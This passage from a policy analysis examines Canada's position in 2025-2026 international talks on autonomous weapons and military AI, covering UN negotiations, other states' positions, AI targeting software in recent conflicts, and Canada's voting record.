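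Stop Killer Robots (2026) wrote in August that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument" would be acceptable that year. It argued this because autonomous weapons were reaching the battlefield, many states wanted legal rules, and negotiators already had a text to start from, in its view. The campaign's demand covers only autonomous weapons, so the treaty it wants could exclude much of the software that Canada's paper is about.

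The humanitarian argument for a treaty is that commanders who don't know what an autonomous weapon will strike cannot easily judge the risk to civilians. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), people who use these weapons will probably not know who or what they will strike, or when and where.

Austria's delegate warned in September 2026 that many different national interpretations could undermine international law, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. States were meeting to prepare for a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the Geneva talks take place. The warning is a problem for Canada because its own 2024 proposal implied that states had not agreed on what the law requires.

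At the same meeting, Russia said international law already applies in full to weapons that use AI. Its delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for more restrictions or prohibitions, and said autonomous weapons had big advantages that could reduce harm. He accepted that humans must keep control, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control.

Canada and Russia agree that existing law applies and that the technology could reduce harm. They differ over who should set the standard for human control. Canada has asked states to agree on one. If each state set its own, an army could count a single approval at the start of a month-long operation as human control, and other governments would have no common standard to cite against it.

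Singapore argued more cautiously against an early treaty. Its delegate said that many states see a binding instrument as the gold standard, but that a premature one would hardly be effective unless the states best able to develop and operate the weapons joined. Canada similarly worries about an arms race in which only some states accept limits.

Canada's own history supports both sides. Martin argues that its legacy in humanitarian treaty-making puts it in a good position to help shape new rules. The best-known example is the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines, signed in Ottawa, which Russia never joined. But in October 2025 the Government of Canada regretted that states had begun withdrawing from the convention for the first time, and blamed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and its threats to other neighbours. The convention shows that states can make a treaty without the major powers,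 but also that some may leave it when one of those powers threatens them.

### Canada and the talks on autonomous weapons

In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement in Geneva for 42 parties to the convention, who said they were ready to negotiate a new instrument on autonomous weapons based on the "rolling text". Canada is not on Bruun and colleagues' list of the 42. It could have joined without committing itself to a treaty because, as they point out, the statement left open whether the instrument would be binding.

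NATO membership does not explain Canada's absence from the statement, because 17 other members of the alliance joined it, including France, Germany and Portugal. None of the five countries that proposed draft rules with Canada in March 2023 joined, but all five that wrote a paper on bias with Canada a year later did.

This pattern fits an older complaint in Project Ploughshares' *No Canadian leadership on autonomous weapons*, which criticises Canada for joining a March 2023 proposal whose principles appeared to be voluntary, instead of one from 23 countries that called for limits on certain weapons. The institute thought key allies' stance probably explained part of Canada's ambiguity.

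Canada's substantive position is closer to that of the treaty's supporters than its absence suggests. Bruun and colleagues report that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC think humanitarian law implicitly requires human control and judgment, while the United States considers them useful guidance for complying with it. Canada's 2024 view that fully autonomous weapons are already unlawful is closer to Austria's position than to that of the United States.

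Canada did not move towards negotiations in the months after the statement. In October 2025 it said it was "encouraged" by the experts' progress and complained that procedural blockages had held back the wider convention. A month later, it praised the talks' "incremental progress".

By March 2026, more than 70 states wanted to negotiate on the rolling text, and Stop Killer Robots counts 66 of them as parties to the convention. Under Article 8, which is rarely used, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must convene a negotiating conference if a majority agrees. A majority of the convention's 128 parties is 65, so the 66 would have been enough if all of them had backed that route. Canada's support would have brought the total to 67.

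The experts, whose "consensus-oriented" discussions Canada had praised, adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes autonomous weapons and recognises the need for control and human judgment. But Brazil complained that the final version dropped references to reliability, predictability and traceability that were in every earlier draft. Reliability is one of Canada's six principles, and Canada had asked all states to apply it.

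Before the review conference that November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that states start negotiations, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention's conferences decide by consensus, so one government can stop an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed:

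- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- By Thursday evening the main terms were in dispute, with "consider and formulate" proposed in place of "negotiate".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions, but no longer said that it would be a treaty.
- By 3.30 a.m., after Russia had reportedly objected, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

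Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and his account of the closed meetings relies partly on what delegates told him. The Associated Press confirms the final wording and reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that Guterres had hoped for more.

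No Canadian statement from the conference has been found, so it is unclear whether Canada was part of the early majority. In a July 2026 brief, the latest assessment of Canada's position, Martin calls its ambiguity understandable but argues that Canada should now support negotiations on the rolling text.

Canada may find it harder to stay neutral if the treaty's supporters take it to another forum. Bruun and colleagues note that supporters could turn to the General Assembly or negotiate outside the UN, as states did for landmines and cluster munitions. The Assembly decides by majority, and Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that a majority would be easy to find. However, voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than accepting a treaty does.

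### Targeting support and civilian harm

Canada suggests that AI could reduce civilian casualties. Project Ploughshares thinks that targeting software makes civilian harm more likely, and cites "Lavender" and "Gospel", which Israel has reportedly used in Gaza. Officially, they support decisions, because a person technically has to approve each target. Project Ploughshares fears that this approval can become "rubber-stamping", in which an officer accepts the software's choice without examining it.

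The US military's use of the Maven Smart System in Iran is another documented case. Martin adds Libya and Ukraine to the places where forces have arguably used AI targeting or autonomous weapons with very little human supervision. These cases show that the technology is in use, but not whether more or fewer civilians died because of it.

To find that out, investigators would need to know what the same officers would have attacked without the software, and they would need records that armed forces rarely publish. Project Ploughshares points out that little is known about how often officers reject the software's recommendations, or whether they understand how the software produces them.

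Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret. If officers approve 98 of every 100 recommendations, the software may be very accurate, or the officers may have stopped checking. Outsiders could tell which only by independently examining a sample of the recommendations, including some that officers rejected.

Harm to civilians depends as much on the number of strikes as on the error rate. Suppose an army attacks 100 targets a week and 10 of them are civilian. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 5 per cent, but also finds targets so quickly that the army attacks 300 a week. It now hits 15 civilian targets a week instead of 10. Canada and Project Ploughshares could then both be right, Canada in saying that the software had reduced human error and Project Ploughshares in saying that it had increased the harm to civilians.

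These numbers are invented, and a real war could produce the opposite result. But they show why better accuracy would not settle the dispute. Canada's principles do not cover the pace of attacks. Its request about overreliance comes close to covering it, because officers who must review 300 targets a week have less time for each.

Canada and Project Ploughshares are closer on remedies. Project Ploughshares wants training that helps operators understand the software and counters automation bias, which is also the subject of one of Canada's requests to the UN. The group goes further by asking for regulations.

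Military AI also raises concerns beyond civilian casualties. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta of the rights groups ARTICLE 19 and Privacy International argue that military AI often depends on data about people's faces, movements and messages collected through mass surveillance. They say human rights law applies to this collection whether or not anyone later uses the data in an armed conflict. On their view, an army could violate the rights of thousands of people by building a targeting tool, even if the tool never misidentified anyone.

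### Sharing technology and protecting it

Canada wants wider access to commercial AI but also wants to keep sensitive military systems away from adversaries. India emphasizes access. At UN talks on 15 June 2026, its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, called for equitable access to AI for developing countries and warned against technological divides, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In the September talks on autonomous weapons, India said new rules should not impede legitimate research or peaceful uses.

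Both governments could support sharing a program that forecasts floods. They are more likely to disagree about software like the tractor counter, which could be retrained to count tanks. Canada's approach would let a supplier withhold such software as a sensitive capability, while a developing country could see the refusal as the kind of divide India warned about.

Project Ploughshares also wants both sharing and protection. It recommends helping states that lack expertise, but it also recommends export controls, partly because armed groups could use civilian AI to attack civilians. Its position has the same tension as Canada's, but it at least proposes that governments assess a technology's likely effects.

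Joris and colleagues question whether governments can separate military from civilian AI, since military systems are often built on general-purpose models and the same companies sell to both civilian and military customers. If they are right, Canada could guard its military software closely and still see adversaries build something similar from commercial products. They would put more of the responsibility on companies, for example by writing human rights conditions into government contracts.

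Canada has shown some interest in how armed forces buy AI. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* lists a side event on responsible procurement of military AI that the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute planned with Canada's defence department. Procurement is a practical place to start because a buyer can demand test results before paying.

### What Canada did after the paper

Canada's later conduct mostly matches its paper. It has supported non-binding work on military AI, even when the United States would not.

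| Date | Event | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Statement by 42 states on negotiating about autonomous weapons | Did not join | Did not join |
| December 2025 | UN resolution 80/58 on military AI | Co-sponsored it | Voted against |
| February 2026 | Summit declaration in A Coruña, Spain | Endorsed it | Did not endorse it |
| June 2026 | UN exchanges on military AI in Geneva | No statement has surfaced | Did not attend |
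| November 2026 | Proposal to negotiate on autonomous weapons | Not among the seven sponsors | Sought weaker wording, according to Løvold |

The General Assembly adopted resolution 80/58 by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Two months earlier, the Government of Canada had called itself "once again fully supportive" of the text. Canada also wanted states to discuss how AI could help with disarmament and arms control, a use it had not included among the examples in its submission.

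Canada's submission had called for states to agree on and implement a "global baseline of responsible governance". Only 35 of the 85 states at the A Coruña summit on responsible military AI endorsed its declaration, and China and the United States were not among them. The summit was the third in the REAIM series, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023. The result suggests that many governments will vote for a UN resolution on military AI but hesitate to endorse more detailed commitments, even voluntary ones.

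Resolution 80/58 led to three days of informal exchanges in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The agenda, UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists an overview of the Secretary-General's report as the opening item. Governments from every region took part, but Joris and colleagues write that Israel and most large technology companies in the field did not actively participate. Canada had wanted companies in the discussion.

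Klare reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia opposed any binding measure, and participants agreed only that more talks would be useful.

Participants in the exchanges gave some attention to both of Canada's requests. The report under discussion already mentioned automation bias, and participants talked about AI errors and the shrinking time for human judgment. They also discussed the gap in capacity between advanced military powers and other states, which relates to the part of Canada's second request about sharing. Neither Klare nor Joris and colleagues mention any discussion of the other part, which is about protecting sensitive capabilities. The participants reached no consensus on measures, so the meeting produced no common standard on the subject of either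 request.

In *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) think the exchanges could lead to a single, more permanent forum, but expect the great powers' reluctance to make that difficult. South Korea proposed that states use the following months to prepare options for the General Assembly's autumn session. No record has surfaced of what the Assembly decided on military AI that autumn, or of any Canadian statement in favour of a permanent forum.
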